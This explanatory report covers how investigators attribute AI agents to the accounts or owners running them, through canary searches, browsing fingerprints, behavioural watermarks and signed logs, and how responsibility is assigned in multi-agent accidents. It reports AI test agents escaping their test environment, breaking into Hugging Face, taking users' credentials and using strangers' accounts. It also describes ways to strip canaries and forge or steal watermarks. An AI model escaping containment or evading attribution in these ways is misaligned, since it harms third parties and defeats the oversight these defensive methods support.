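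## Tracing an unidentified agent to the account that runs it

An agent that breaks into a company's servers won't present an honest credential, and the evidence of who runs it is split between the victim and the AI provider whose model the agent uses. The victim's logs show what the agent did. The provider can see which account made each request to its model, but it can't easily tell which customer the victim is complaining about. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call the task of connecting the agent's actions to the account "agent attribution".

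### How Hugging Face's intruder was identified by accident

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had used a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. The company still didn't know which model powered the agents, or whether that model ran on an AI provider's servers.

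The agents were OpenAI's. The company had been testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, and the agents had got out of the test environment. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that its staff took days to connect the agents to the break-in. On 17 July they contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led them to investigate their own agents, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they told Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of these credentials because its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents kept their files. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models on 21 July.

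These clues were convincing when combined with each other and with OpenAI's own records of the agents' work, but none would have settled the matter alone. Some credentials that the agents used were already public, and an intruder can leave another party's name behind, as the Olympic Destroyer hackers did with Lazarus.

An investigator who relied on account names would have blamed the wrong people. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The agents also ran part of the attack through an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored files in a stranger's account at another company. OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve their test, so any suspicion that fell on these people was a by-product, as it usually is with cloned number plates.

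### Planting a canary

Chocron and colleagues propose a more direct way to connect the two sets of records. A canary is distinctive content that someone plants so that they can recognise it later. Their protocol has four steps:

1. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a canary where the agent will read it. This could be a reply to a scam agent's message or a file on a server that the agent is exploring.
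2. The investigator records when the agent read it.
3. The investigator sends the canary and a short time window to each AI provider that takes part.
4. Each provider searches what its customers' agents sent to the model in that window and ranks the sessions that match. It can then warn or suspend an account, or pass the result on for legal action.

The protocol works because an agent has to send what it has read to the model before the model can generate the next action. The provider runs the search, so the investigator doesn't see unrelated customers' sessions.

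The simplest canary is a random code, for example in a made-up order number. When the operator didn't filter the agent's input, the search found every code the researchers had put in a conversation or server response. A long random code will almost never turn up in a stranger's session by chance. But an operator who expects canaries can use software to strip out or rewrite anything that looks like a code, and some ordinary web page summarisers lose codes too.

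For such cases the researchers designed canaries that depend on meaning. The investigator starts with a list of about 30 properties, such as a writing habit or the purpose of a web page, and secretly picks a few at random. Software then rewrites the content so that it has all the chosen properties. The provider uses a classifier to look for these properties, and a session matches if it has enough of them. The table shows results with five planted properties. A match required three of the five in conversations and four elsewhere.

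| Setting | Marked sessions found | After general rewording | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the targeted attack, the operator knew the whole list of properties but not which ones the investigator had picked. Rewriting them all hid most of the marked conversations, but it can also damage what the agent needs to read. In separate runs of the hacking exercises, the rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% with six planted properties and from 31% to 9% with seven.

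The marked web pages and exercises were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The false-match rate for the exercises comes from only 150 sessions.

### How many innocent accounts a search finds

A provider compares the canary with every session in the time window, so false matches add up as they do in a face search. At a stricter setting, with nine properties planted in a conversation and six needed for a match, the search found 79% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2% of unmarked ones. If 10,000 unmarked conversations were under way at the time, about 20 would match. Any one account on the list would have about a 4% chance of being the right one, even if the investigator had asked the right provider. A match would therefore justify investigating an account further, but not suspending it.

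A second canary with newly drawn properties could shorten the list. If the two searches were independent, 10,000 innocent conversations would produce 0.04 double matches on average, and the right conversation would pass both searches 62% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because a conversation that naturally has many of the listed properties is more likely to match twice. An investigator would need to measure the dependence before relying on the 0.04 figure.

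Even a perfect match with a random code shows only that some agent using the account read the canary. If the canary is on a public page, a harmless agent might read it and lead the investigator to that agent's owner. Chocron and colleagues argue that a canary in the wrong place goes unread and so doesn't cause false matches, but this is true only if no other agent comes across it. Putting the canary in a private reply to the harmful agent largely avoids this problem.

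The account holder may also be a victim. Someone may have stolen their API key, or a malicious web page may have hijacked their agent. When an agent is hijacked, Chocron and colleagues still hold the account responsible for the session, but they recognise that an outsider caused the harm and that the response should reflect this.

### What the canary protocol takes on trust

All the attackers in Chocron and colleagues' experiments try to avoid a match. None attempts deliberate framing, which would mean making the search return somebody else. The false-match rates above are therefore false-positive rates, and the forgery rate is unknown.

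The protocol also assumes an honest provider that searches its logs properly and keeps each session linked to the right account. The analysis excludes dishonest and compromised providers. It also assumes that the provider can authenticate the investigator, accepts only requests with a legitimate basis, limits and records those requests, and hides them from the suspect.

The Hugging Face case shows how much depends on the provider's honesty, because OpenAI was both the provider and the operator. For a canary to work, OpenAI would have had to search its own internal tests as well as its customers' sessions. It came forward when it found the connection, but a company in that position has a reason to report that it found nothing, or to blame a customer. An empty result could also mean that the agent used a model on the operator's own hardware, which the protocol doesn't cover.

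An accused customer could check a result more easily if the investigator and the provider made dated commitments, like those for watermark keys. The investigator could commit to the canary before planting it, and the provider could regularly deposit hashes of its logs. The hashes would expose later changes to the logs but not entries that were false from the start. Chocron and colleagues recommend that the provider's abuse team or a legal process review each match before anyone acts on it, and that the threshold reflect the harm a false match would do.

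### Recognising an agent by how it browses

A website can study an agent's visit without anyone else's help. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a site with seven test pages and sent six web agents through it 30 times each. They compared the agents' visits with those of 30 people and three traditional crawlers. The site recorded the timing of requests, the technical details of each connection, and what the visitor did with the mouse and keyboard.

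The agents behaved quite differently from one another. Skyvern filled in forms without pressing any keys, and another agent's requests usually contained combinations of technical details that no real browser would send. Only two of the six agents clicked a button that appeared when the mouse moved over a panel.

With the mouse and keyboard data, a classifier correctly identified every visit, whether by an agent or a person. Without that data, its accuracy was 86% from timing alone, 82% from the headers that browsers send with each request, and 77% from the way the visitor set up its encrypted connections. With only headers or only connection details, it never recognised Gemini's agent, which looked almost the same as Claude's and ChatGPT's. It also did worse early in a visit, scoring only a little over 60% after three requests on a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications.

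The classifier's perfect score applies only to agents in its training data. Like SPRINT, the classifier has to choose from a fixed list, so it would label an unfamiliar agent as a known visitor. Kang and colleagues didn't test agents, versions or browser settings that were missing from the training data, and they gave every agent the same instructions on the same site. With 30 visits per agent, the classifier's true error rate for any one agent could also be nearly 10%.

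They didn't test imitation either. They discuss how hard it would be for an agent to pass as a human but leave the experiments for later, and they don't consider one agent posing as another. They consider the connection details the hardest part to fake, but they cite a public software library that can imitate some of them. GhostPrint trained cheap models to pass as expensive ones, which is another reason not to assume that imitation is difficult.

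Despite the paper's title, this method identifies a product, not its user. A match with ChatGPT's agent applies equally to everyone who uses that agent. A wrong match would probably harm the company behind the product and its honest customers, whom the website may block.

### Marking an agent's choice of actions

An agent's owner can also prepare for disputes about what the agent did. Agents often have several sensible next actions, such as opening one of two search results. A behavioural watermark uses a secret key to nudge these choices, much as a green-list watermark nudges a model's choice of words. Someone with the key can later look for the resulting pattern in a log of the agent's actions.

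These logs may pass through marketplaces and other companies' servers, where a forger could collect them and learn the pattern, as in text watermark stealing. AgentAnchor, which Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, designed to prevent this, works roughly as follows:

1. Each session gets a new public identifier, which appears in the log.
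2. At each step, the agent's model gives every available action a probability. The software also sorts the agent's last three observations into broad categories.
3. The software combines the secret key, the session identifier and these categories into a key for that step.
4. The step key divides the available actions into two groups. It also helps to select some of the eight binary digits in the owner's number. If the selected digits add up to an odd number, the software makes one group more likely, and if they add up to an even number, it favours the other.
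5. To check a log, a verifier with the secret key repeats the calculations and finds which of the 256 possible owner numbers best fits the actions.

The verifier also scores the log with many random keys. It calculates a p-value from how many of them score at least as well as the real key, with the same formula that Google can use to compare a disputed picture with unmarked ones. The forgery tests used 999 random keys and a threshold of one in 1,000, so a log passed only if the real key scored higher than all of them.

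At the setting used in the tests, the nudge raises the favoured group's share from 50% to about 91% if the two groups start out equally likely. Rahaman and colleagues don't claim that marked agents do their tasks as well as unmarked ones.

### Why each session needs a new identifier

The researchers let an attacker study up to 200 watermarked logs of an agent doing simulated household tasks. The attacker estimated which actions the watermark favoured in each situation, then rewrote 50 unmarked logs to look like the owner's. The table shows how many of the 50 passed once the attacker had studied all 200. "Detected" means the log matched an owner the accuser had named in advance, and "attributed" means the verifier worked out the owner from the log.

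| What the step key depended on | Detected | Attributed to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Step number and recent actions, similar to AgentMark | 17 | 8 |
| Preceding actions, similar to SeqWM | 9 | 4 |
| Categories of observations, without a session identifier | 41 | 21 |
| Categories and a fresh session identifier (AgentAnchor) | 1 | 0 |

AgentMark and SeqWM are earlier behavioural watermarks. The experiment copied only the way they form keys, so it doesn't measure how easy the complete systems are to forge. The verifier detected 44 to 48 of 50 genuine logs under each of the four designs, so AgentAnchor's low forgery rate didn't come from a much weaker mark.

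Suppose an agent in a kitchen can open either the fridge or a cupboard. Without a session identifier, the same situation always produces the same key. If the watermark favours the fridge, it will do so every time, and an observer can learn this from the logs. A new identifier changes the key, so what the observer learned from earlier sessions is useless.

Rahaman and colleagues also prove that a forger who has seen only other sessions has at most about a one in 1,000 chance of passing each check, however many logs the forger collects. The proof is much stronger evidence than 50 attempts could give. It assumes that the secret key is safe, that the encryption-like function behind the step keys is sound, and that the forger can't see the verifier's results. The limit applies to each attempt, so a forger who submits 1,000 logs could expect up to about one false detection.

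The single detection in the table is consistent with this limit. The main evaluation included 672 checks of forged logs with fresh identifiers, and chance alone could produce up to about 0.67 false detections on average across them. The researchers reported the detection as a failure because they had set a target of zero.

Reusing identifiers removes the protection. When the attacker's 200 logs included the sessions that the forged logs claimed to come from, the verifier detected 44 of the 50 forgeries as the owner's and attributed 25 to the owner. Combining logs normally makes the result more reliable, but when the verifier combined forged logs in groups of five, it attributed all 30 groups to the owner.

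The paper suggests that a marketplace, a gateway or the verifier could issue the identifiers. But a marketplace may be a party to the dispute, so the owner's software should also keep a list of past identifiers and refuse to use one twice.

### What a behavioural watermark can't prove

AgentAnchor doesn't protect an owner against edited copies of genuine logs. Rahaman and colleagues classify such edits as attempts to remove the mark, so their forgery results don't include them. After they replaced 30% of the actions in genuine logs, the verifier still attributed all ten groups of five logs to the owner. An attribution therefore shows that the owner's agent took some of the actions, but not that it took the damaging one. If the agent signed each log entry, the owner could show which entries someone had changed.

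AgentAnchor lacks non-frameability because anyone who holds the secret key can produce evidence against any of the 256 owner numbers. The verifier can also name the wrong owner without any forgery, as it did eight times in 2,970 checks of individual edited logs.

The verifier gives no answer if the session identifier is missing or inconsistent, if two owner numbers fit equally well, or if the log has too few different marked steps to determine all eight digits. This happens often with single logs. The verifier correctly attributed 42 of 50 household logs but only 13 of 30 from a simulated shopping site. When given logs in groups of five, it attributed all of them correctly.

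In *LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent shows its mark only when the owner sends a request with a secret authentication code, so ordinary logs contain no pattern for an observer to learn. The method can help an owner find out whether another company is reselling the agent, which is its purpose, but it can't identify the agent in an ordinary log from last month.

### Which method to use

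| | Canary search | Browsing fingerprint | AgentAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | The AI provider and an authorised investigator | Only the website | The agent's owner, in advance, and a trusted verifier |
| What a match names | An account | A type of agent | A registered owner |
| Who could be wrongly named | A customer with a similar session, a stolen key or a hijacked agent | The maker of a similar or imitated agent | An owner whose key leaked, whose session identifiers repeat, or whose log someone edited |
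| When to give no answer | Several accounts match about equally well, or other agents could have read the canary | The visitor doesn't closely resemble any known agent, or has made only a few requests | The session identifier is missing or reused, or there are too few marked steps |

For an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a canary search is the most promising of the three methods. A hostile operator has no reason to watermark its agent, and a fingerprint can't lead to an account, though it could help the investigator decide which provider to ask first. If the canary is a random code, asking the wrong provider does little harm because that provider will almost certainly find nothing. A canary that depends on meaning is riskier because even the wrong provider is likely to find innocent customers who match.

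## Deciding which agent caused a harm from shared records

Investigators may know who runs every agent involved in an accident and still disagree about which agent caused it. Suppose a planning agent tells a warehouse robot to speed up, a second agent passes the order on, a supervising agent fails to stop the robot, and the robot hits a worker. Signatures can show who sent each message, but all the agents played some part, and each owner has an incentive to blame the others.

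### Why the sender may not be at fault

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. A later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair reached the final answer. An agent that only repeated the wrong pair would have signed a false message without making the original mistake. Tracing the answer back to the program doesn't identify the agent at fault either, because the program's output was correct.

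An agent can also be blamed for failing to catch a mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes up a fact and a second agent whose job is to check facts. If the checker misses the error, the paper blames the checker, because until then the team could still have recovered. In the Who&When benchmark, the decisive error is instead the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed, which would usually be the made-up fact. The two approaches can therefore identify different agents for the same failure.

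Experts who labelled the 220 failures in Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, TraceElephant, also disagreed at first. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did.

### How well software finds the culprit

The usual automated method is to give a language model the agents' log and ask it which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. Who&When tests this on 184 failed runs. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that the best methods in the original 2025 study named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Special training helps. The small model in *AgenTracer*, trained on failures with known causes, beat much larger commercial models of 2025 by up to 18%.

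The table shows some of the best results from 2026.

| Method and failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| BLADE, Who&When, hand-built teams | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| BLADE, Who&When, automatically built teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| BLADE, average of five sets of failures | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| TraceElephant, complete log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, complete log and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

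BLADE checks how each agent used the information it received. Giving the model only a map of the dependencies between steps had mixed effects, but adding these checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

BLADE's average is high partly because three of the five sets contain planted errors. *Who&When Pro* created these sets by replaying successful runs up to some point and then inserting a mistake, so the right answer was known. BLADE found the right step for 80.9% of the planted errors in an agent system called Magentic-One, but for only 31.0% of the natural errors in Who&When's hand-built teams, which use the same system. Planted errors may be easier to spot, although the runs could differ in other ways.

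The TraceElephant figures are for methods that were given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the best method identified the responsible agent 60.6% of the time and the step 27.6% of the time. Much of the difficulty comes from missing information. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not what they received, and Chen and colleagues found that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from those records. In their own tests, adding the agents' inputs and details of the system raised step accuracy from 17% to 30%.

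At these rates, about a third of accusations would name the wrong agent. Language models also named a culprit in all 300 accidents that Du and Chen simulated with no agent at fault, even though they were allowed to answer "NONE".

All these methods assume that the log is genuine. When Du and Chen ran their own software on unsigned logs with forged entries, it blamed an innocent agent in all 450 tests.

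### What a record has to prove

A dependable record has to establish who wrote each entry, in what order the agents acted, and that nothing is missing.

Digital signatures establish authorship, subject to the problems with stolen and shared keys described earlier. A signed log entry commits the signer to the entry's accuracy, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, but it doesn't prove that the event happened. It doesn't prove intent either, as the ink cartridge example showed, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that more cryptography can't solve this problem.

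Order matters because an instruction to stop the robot is useful before the collision and useless afterwards.

Completeness is the hardest property of a record to establish. Suppose a company says its agent never sent customer data to outsiders, and the only evidence is the agent's own log. If the agent can leave out entries, the log may look the same whether or not the agent sent the data. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that an auditor who wants to avoid wrong answers can only call such a claim undecidable.

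*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that whoever receives an agent's request sign a receipt with a key the agent never holds, so that neither the agent nor its operator can forge the receipt. The agent should also sign the request, as it signed the order in the earlier purchase example, to stop a dishonest recipient from framing the agent.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash chain fixes the order of the entries. For each new entry, the software computes

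link = Hash(entry, previous link)

If someone changes, removes or moves an entry, its link and all later links no longer match the log. But the log's owner could change an entry and recompute the whole chain, so someone else has to sign or keep a copy of the latest link.

A Merkle tree makes it quicker to check a single entry. The software hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. To prove that an entry is in the log, its owner only has to supply the hashes that combine with it on the way to the root. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a log of this kind for AI agents. With 10,000 entries, each proof takes 448 bytes, enough for 14 hashes of 32 bytes. With a plain chain, a checker might have to recompute thousands of links.

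A Merkle tree can also prove that today's log extends last week's without changing it. But Zhang's log is on the user's own computer, so anyone with full control of that computer could rebuild it. Outsiders can detect this only if they have kept copies of earlier roots.

### Agent non-repudiation

Non-repudiation means that a party can't credibly deny having done something. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, extend the idea from scientific results to agents. Their definition starts from a list of the kinds of action the record must cover, such as file changes, messages and the creation of further agents. A system provides agent non-repudiation if every such action has an entry that fixes:

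- which agent acted
- what information went in and came out
- where the action falls in the sequence.

Nobody, including the agent's operator, can later deny or change any of these without a checker noticing and finding the altered entry.

Keita and Homan also require completeness "by construction", meaning the software must commit the entry before it lets the action take effect. Telling an agent to keep a log isn't enough, because a faulty agent could act and skip the entry. If agents create other agents, the entries must show which agent created which, so that nobody can reassign an action from one agent to another without being noticed.

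A tool called K-Veritas chains the entries in a record and has an outside server sign the start of the record and the final link. Its guarantee covers only the listed kinds of action. The guarantee also fails if someone steals the server's key, and software of this type can't detect when a tampered operating system gives it false information. Even a perfect record of this kind shows only what each agent did, so investigators still have to work out which actions caused the harm.

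### How Audita assigns responsibility

Du and Chen's system, also called Audita, combines a signed record with a method for working out causes:

1. Each message contains its content, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect it should have. The author signs all of this.
2. A recorder stores the messages with receipts from the recipients. At regular intervals it seals the latest batch with a Merkle root and chains it to the previous batch. The operator, the manufacturer, the insurer and the regulator can all keep the result.
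3. After an accident, the investigator defines the harm precisely, for example as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. The software follows the citations back from that event.
4. The software discards every command whose effect never reached the harm.
5. It grades the remaining messages by how far the harm depended on them.
6. It re-runs the incident without each supposed cause. If the risk of harm doesn't fall by a set margin, it doesn't report that cause.
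7. It compares each agent's conduct with the duties that the agent's owner or operator registered for it.

When an agent cites a message, it records that it acted because of that message, so investigators don't have to guess from a log's wording which order a robot was following.

The final report covers duty, breach, causation and harm, the four parts of a negligence claim. Du and Chen intend it as evidence for courts and insurers, who would still decide who pays.

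### Two orders that were each enough

Suppose agents A and B each order the robot to speed up, and either order alone would have made it hit the worker.

| Order removed | Does the robot hit the worker? |
|---|---|
| Neither | Yes |
| A's | Yes |
| B's | Yes |
| Both | No |

If investigators ask only whether the collision would have happened without A, they will clear A. The same question clears B, so it seems that nobody caused the collision. Audita instead looks for the smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented it. The degree of responsibility is

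1 / (c + w)

where c is the number of messages in that set and w is the number of other recorded facts that the test has to hold fixed. Here c is 2 and w is 0, so A and B each get a degree of 1/2. With three such orders, each agent would get 1/3.

These degrees aren't shares of the damages, because they can add up to more than 1. If both orders went through the same dispatcher, removing the dispatcher's message would have been enough to prevent the collision, so the dispatcher's degree is 1 and the three degrees add up to 2. If the dispatcher only passed the orders on faithfully, the software labels it as a relay.

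A failure to act can count as a cause too. If A gives the only order and a supervising agent fails to send a required stop command, A and the supervisor each get a degree of 1, because either could have prevented the harm.

Step 4 matters if B's order had no effect, for example because someone had locked the machine it controlled. A's degree is then 1 and B's is 0, even if the text of the messages is the same as before. B may still have broken a rule by giving a dangerous order, which is recorded separately in the report.

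If someone deletes B's order after the recorder has sealed it, the seal shows that something is missing. The software then gives A's degree of responsibility as a range from 1/2 to 1, because A might have been solely responsible. In 450 tests with deleted messages, the range always included the correct value.

### Test results

Du and Chen tested Audita in a simulated factory, using types of accident based mostly on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of those records involved two orders that were each enough to cause the accident, and they took that type from legal and philosophical writing. Audita assigned the right degree of responsibility in every main type of accident and blamed nobody for the 300 accidents without a culprit.

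A separate program calculated the right answers used for scoring, but it used the same definitions of cause and duty as Audita. The perfect scores therefore show that Audita applies its definitions correctly, but not that a court would accept those definitions.

The researchers also tested a team of language models that solved school maths problems. The error in the reported degrees of responsibility was 0.159 for Audita and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. The judge was an open model from 2024, so the gap may be smaller with a current one. A method based on Shapley values, which average each participant's contribution over all possible groups, had an error of 0.223. It did better than Audita with the weakest of three language models.

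Most existing logs have no signatures and don't allow reruns. On Who&When, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the judges.

Large incidents are also a problem because each additional candidate cause roughly doubles the computing time. With 14 candidates, the software took 62 seconds. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 47 days.

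### How insiders can involve an innocent agent

Signatures and seals stop outsiders from adding false messages, but an insider with a valid key can still frame another agent by acting so that a harm really does depend on that agent's proper message. Every signature is then valid, and a rerun correctly shows that the harm wouldn't have happened without the framed agent.

Du and Chen tested two versions of this attack in 600 simulated incidents. The victim's degree of responsibility rose to 1 in all 600, but the software never found the victim culpable.

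Audita finds an agent culpable only if the agent both played a causal role in the harm and breached a registered duty. It determines whether there was a breach using the agent's own signed messages, any required messages the agent failed to send, and the recorded information available to the agent, but not other agents' accusations. An insider can therefore give a rule-following agent a causal role but can't create the breach needed to find it culpable.

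This goes further than non-frameability, which protects honest parties against false evidence. It separates involvement from culpability, so honest parties are protected even when the evidence is true. Du and Chen trace the idea to PeerReview, a 2007 system in which honest computers could refute false accusations because every computer signed its messages. PeerReview checks each computer against a program with predictable outputs, and no such program exists for language models.

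Du and Chen prove their result mathematically, and most of it follows directly from how they define a breach. The 600 tests add little support, since the researchers derived both attacks from their own theory. The tests mainly show that the software works as designed.

Audita can also look for the framers by replacing the insiders' behaviour with a standard declared for them, such as the behaviour of the manufacturer's unmodified agent. If the victim then no longer has a causal role, the software lists how the insiders departed from that standard. It identified the attacker in all 600 incidents. But an insider who broke no registered duty would also count only as involved, not culpable.

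The protection depends heavily on the duties. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the facts, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Someone who can rewrite the duties after an accident can choose one that the victim broke, so the recorder should seal the list of duties as well.

An agent that normally follows its rules may break them after receiving a misleading message. Audita would then find it culpable, because the agent itself broke the rules. An agent can be guaranteed to avoid this only if it follows its rules whatever messages it receives, and few developers could promise that about a language model.

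An agent that fulfills every duty and still makes a harmful mistake isn't culpable. Du and Chen prove that an auditor working only from the record can't catch all such mistakes without sometimes condemning an agent that followed the rules.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Du and Chen assume that investigators can replay the system exactly, that all influence between agents goes through the record, and that nobody steals a key.

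Exact replay requires fixed models, settings and random numbers, and even running several jobs at once can change the results. Companies rarely offer this for models on their own servers. Audita then has to run the incident many times with and without the supposed cause. The observed risk must fall by the chosen margin plus

2 × √(ln(4/α) / (2n))

where n is the number of runs of each version and α is the accepted chance of a false report. If α is 5%, the extra amount is about 30 percentage points with 100 runs and 9 points with 1,000. Audita would therefore miss many real causes. The protection against false findings of culpability should mostly survive, because checking for a breach doesn't require a replay. The search for the framers does require one.

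The assumption about influence is harder to meet because agents may share files, or a person may give one of them an instruction by phone. For China's identity system, He and colleagues similarly concede that harms outside the signed channels need conventional evidence. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that an automated attribution method wrongly blamed the model in all 64 confirmed cases of harm from corrupted agent memory.

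When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between agents off the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility on their scale. It didn't assign too much responsibility to anyone in 1,200 tests. But it could still wrongly find a breach when an agent correctly followed an unrecorded instruction, because the agent could seem to have ignored its recorded ones.

If someone steals a key, the protection fails completely. The thief can sign a message that both causes the harm and breaks one of the victim's duties, and Audita will find the victim culpable. Replaying the incident won't clear the victim, because the message did cause the harm. The victim would need evidence from outside the record, such as a login from an unfamiliar computer or proof that the agent wasn't running at the time.

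## Acting on a match and handling a claim of framing

People wrongly identified by an automated system often have independent evidence, such as a bank statement for the day in question. That evidence helps only if somebody looks at it before acting on the match.

### Three arrests after face matches

In three recent American cases, police arrested someone after a face match and the charges later collapsed. Nobody has reported that these matches were forged, but a framer who produced a convincing false match could have caused the same events.

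Police arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, in July 2025 for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports from the charging documents that Fargo police had used face recognition to identify her as the suspect in surveillance videos. She spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026), and didn't go free until December. Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota, and that her bank records showed her in Tennessee at the time of the crime. Fargo's police chief admitted in March 2026 that the investigation had gone wrong. Lipps is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely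 accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, spent a night in jail in 2024, accused of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. Most of the details come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives only his side. It alleges that an officer photographed the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. A sergeant in another department then ran pictures of similar quality through a face search and reported a "93% match on facial features". The complaint points out that this doesn't mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the man.

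According to the complaint, the investigating officer knew several facts that pointed away from Dillon but left them out of his warrant application. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer. Plate readers hadn't recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county that day, the day before or the day after. Dillon had told the officer by phone that he had never been to the town and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose.

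It did mention that the manager had picked Dillon from six photographs. The complaint argues that this only repeated the software's mistake. The software had selected Dillon because he looked like the suspect, while the police had selected the other five men because they looked like Dillon, so he was likely to be the closest match to the man the manager remembered. This seems right, though the line-up still had a little value because she could have rejected all six. According to the complaint, witnesses picked the wrong person from such a line-up in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the US.

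The state attorney's office dropped the case weeks after the arrest, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's face recognition system, told ABC News that results are "never 'matches'" and blamed the officer for treating one as enough for an arrest. Dillon originally sued the sheriff's office too, but the amended complaint does not list it as a defendant.

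In the third case, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank when someone presented the cheque, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). His lawsuit accuses a detective of relying solely on face recognition, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

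Dillon and Osorio both allege in their complaints that the police department's policy already treated face recognition results as leads only. Dillon adds that the policy gave officers no concrete guidance on how to check a lead. An officer who shows a witness six photographs can sincerely believe he has followed such a policy.

### What the Kentucky judge decided

In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Osorio's case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also saw good reason to think that the detective would not have gotten a warrant if he had fully explained how he came to suspect Osorio.

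Meredith was ruling on an early request to dismiss the case, so he assumed that the facts in the complaint were true and asked whether they would amount to a violation of the law. He hasn't found that the detective relied on the match alone. Meredith also refused, for now, to grant qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The detective can raise that defence again once the evidence is in, and judges elsewhere don't have to follow the decision.

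The ruling also leaves open how much corroboration is enough. If a line-up like the one in Dillon's case counts as corroboration, the ruling would have prevented few of the known wrongful arrests. Detroit and Indiana prohibit arrests that rest only on a face recognition result followed by a photo line-up, according to the ACLU. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, ID Tech reports.

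### Steps to take before acting on a match

These steps apply to a platform or an employer as much as to the police:

1. Save the original item, the system's full output, the threshold and the software version.
2. Write down exactly what the match is supposed to show.
3. Look for evidence that whoever forged the match couldn't also have forged.
4. Tell the accused what matched, and record their answer.
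5. Let someone independent repeat the test.
6. Choose a reversible measure until this is done.

Saving the original is easy for text but harder for other material. A company may not be allowed to keep illegal images, and the vendor of an online detector may replace the version that produced the result. In Dillon's case the police had the surveillance footage, but the complaint alleges that they searched with photographs of a screen. Anyone rerunning a search needs to know which picture was used.

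Writing down the claim takes almost no effort, but it makes accusations sound weaker, which may be why people skip it. "A 93% match" sounds like an identification, while "The software listed this man among several people who resemble the suspect" describes a lead and prompts the reader to ask how many others were on the list. The complaint alleges that the sergeant didn't pass on the number of candidates or their scores, and that the investigator never asked.

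Corroboration is the most important step against a framer, but a second piece of evidence adds little if forging the first also produced it.

| Match | Adds little against a framer | Adds more |
|---|---|---|
| Face in a picture from an unknown sender | A second face search, or a witness who picks the same face | Phone or payment records that show where the person was |
| Number plate on camera | The same plate on another camera | The car's own location records, or damage that the clone lacks |
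| A user's watermark in a text | More texts from the same source with the same mark | The provider's record of what the account generated |
| An agent's signature | Other messages signed with the same key | Hosting records that show whether the agent was running |

The man in the McDonald's seems to have ordered through an app or website, because he collected food without ordering at the counter. According to the complaint, the police never asked for the order records, which might have led them to an account, a phone number or a bank card. Such records take time to get, often require a court order and may expose an innocent person's private life. Some will be gone by the time anyone asks for them. Without corroboration, the match remains only a lead.

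The failure to find Dillon's vehicles on plate readers helped him but didn't prove his innocence, because the readers don't cover every road and he could in theory have borrowed a car. If someone had been framing him, they might also have cloned his plate, and the same search would then have seemed to confirm his guilt.

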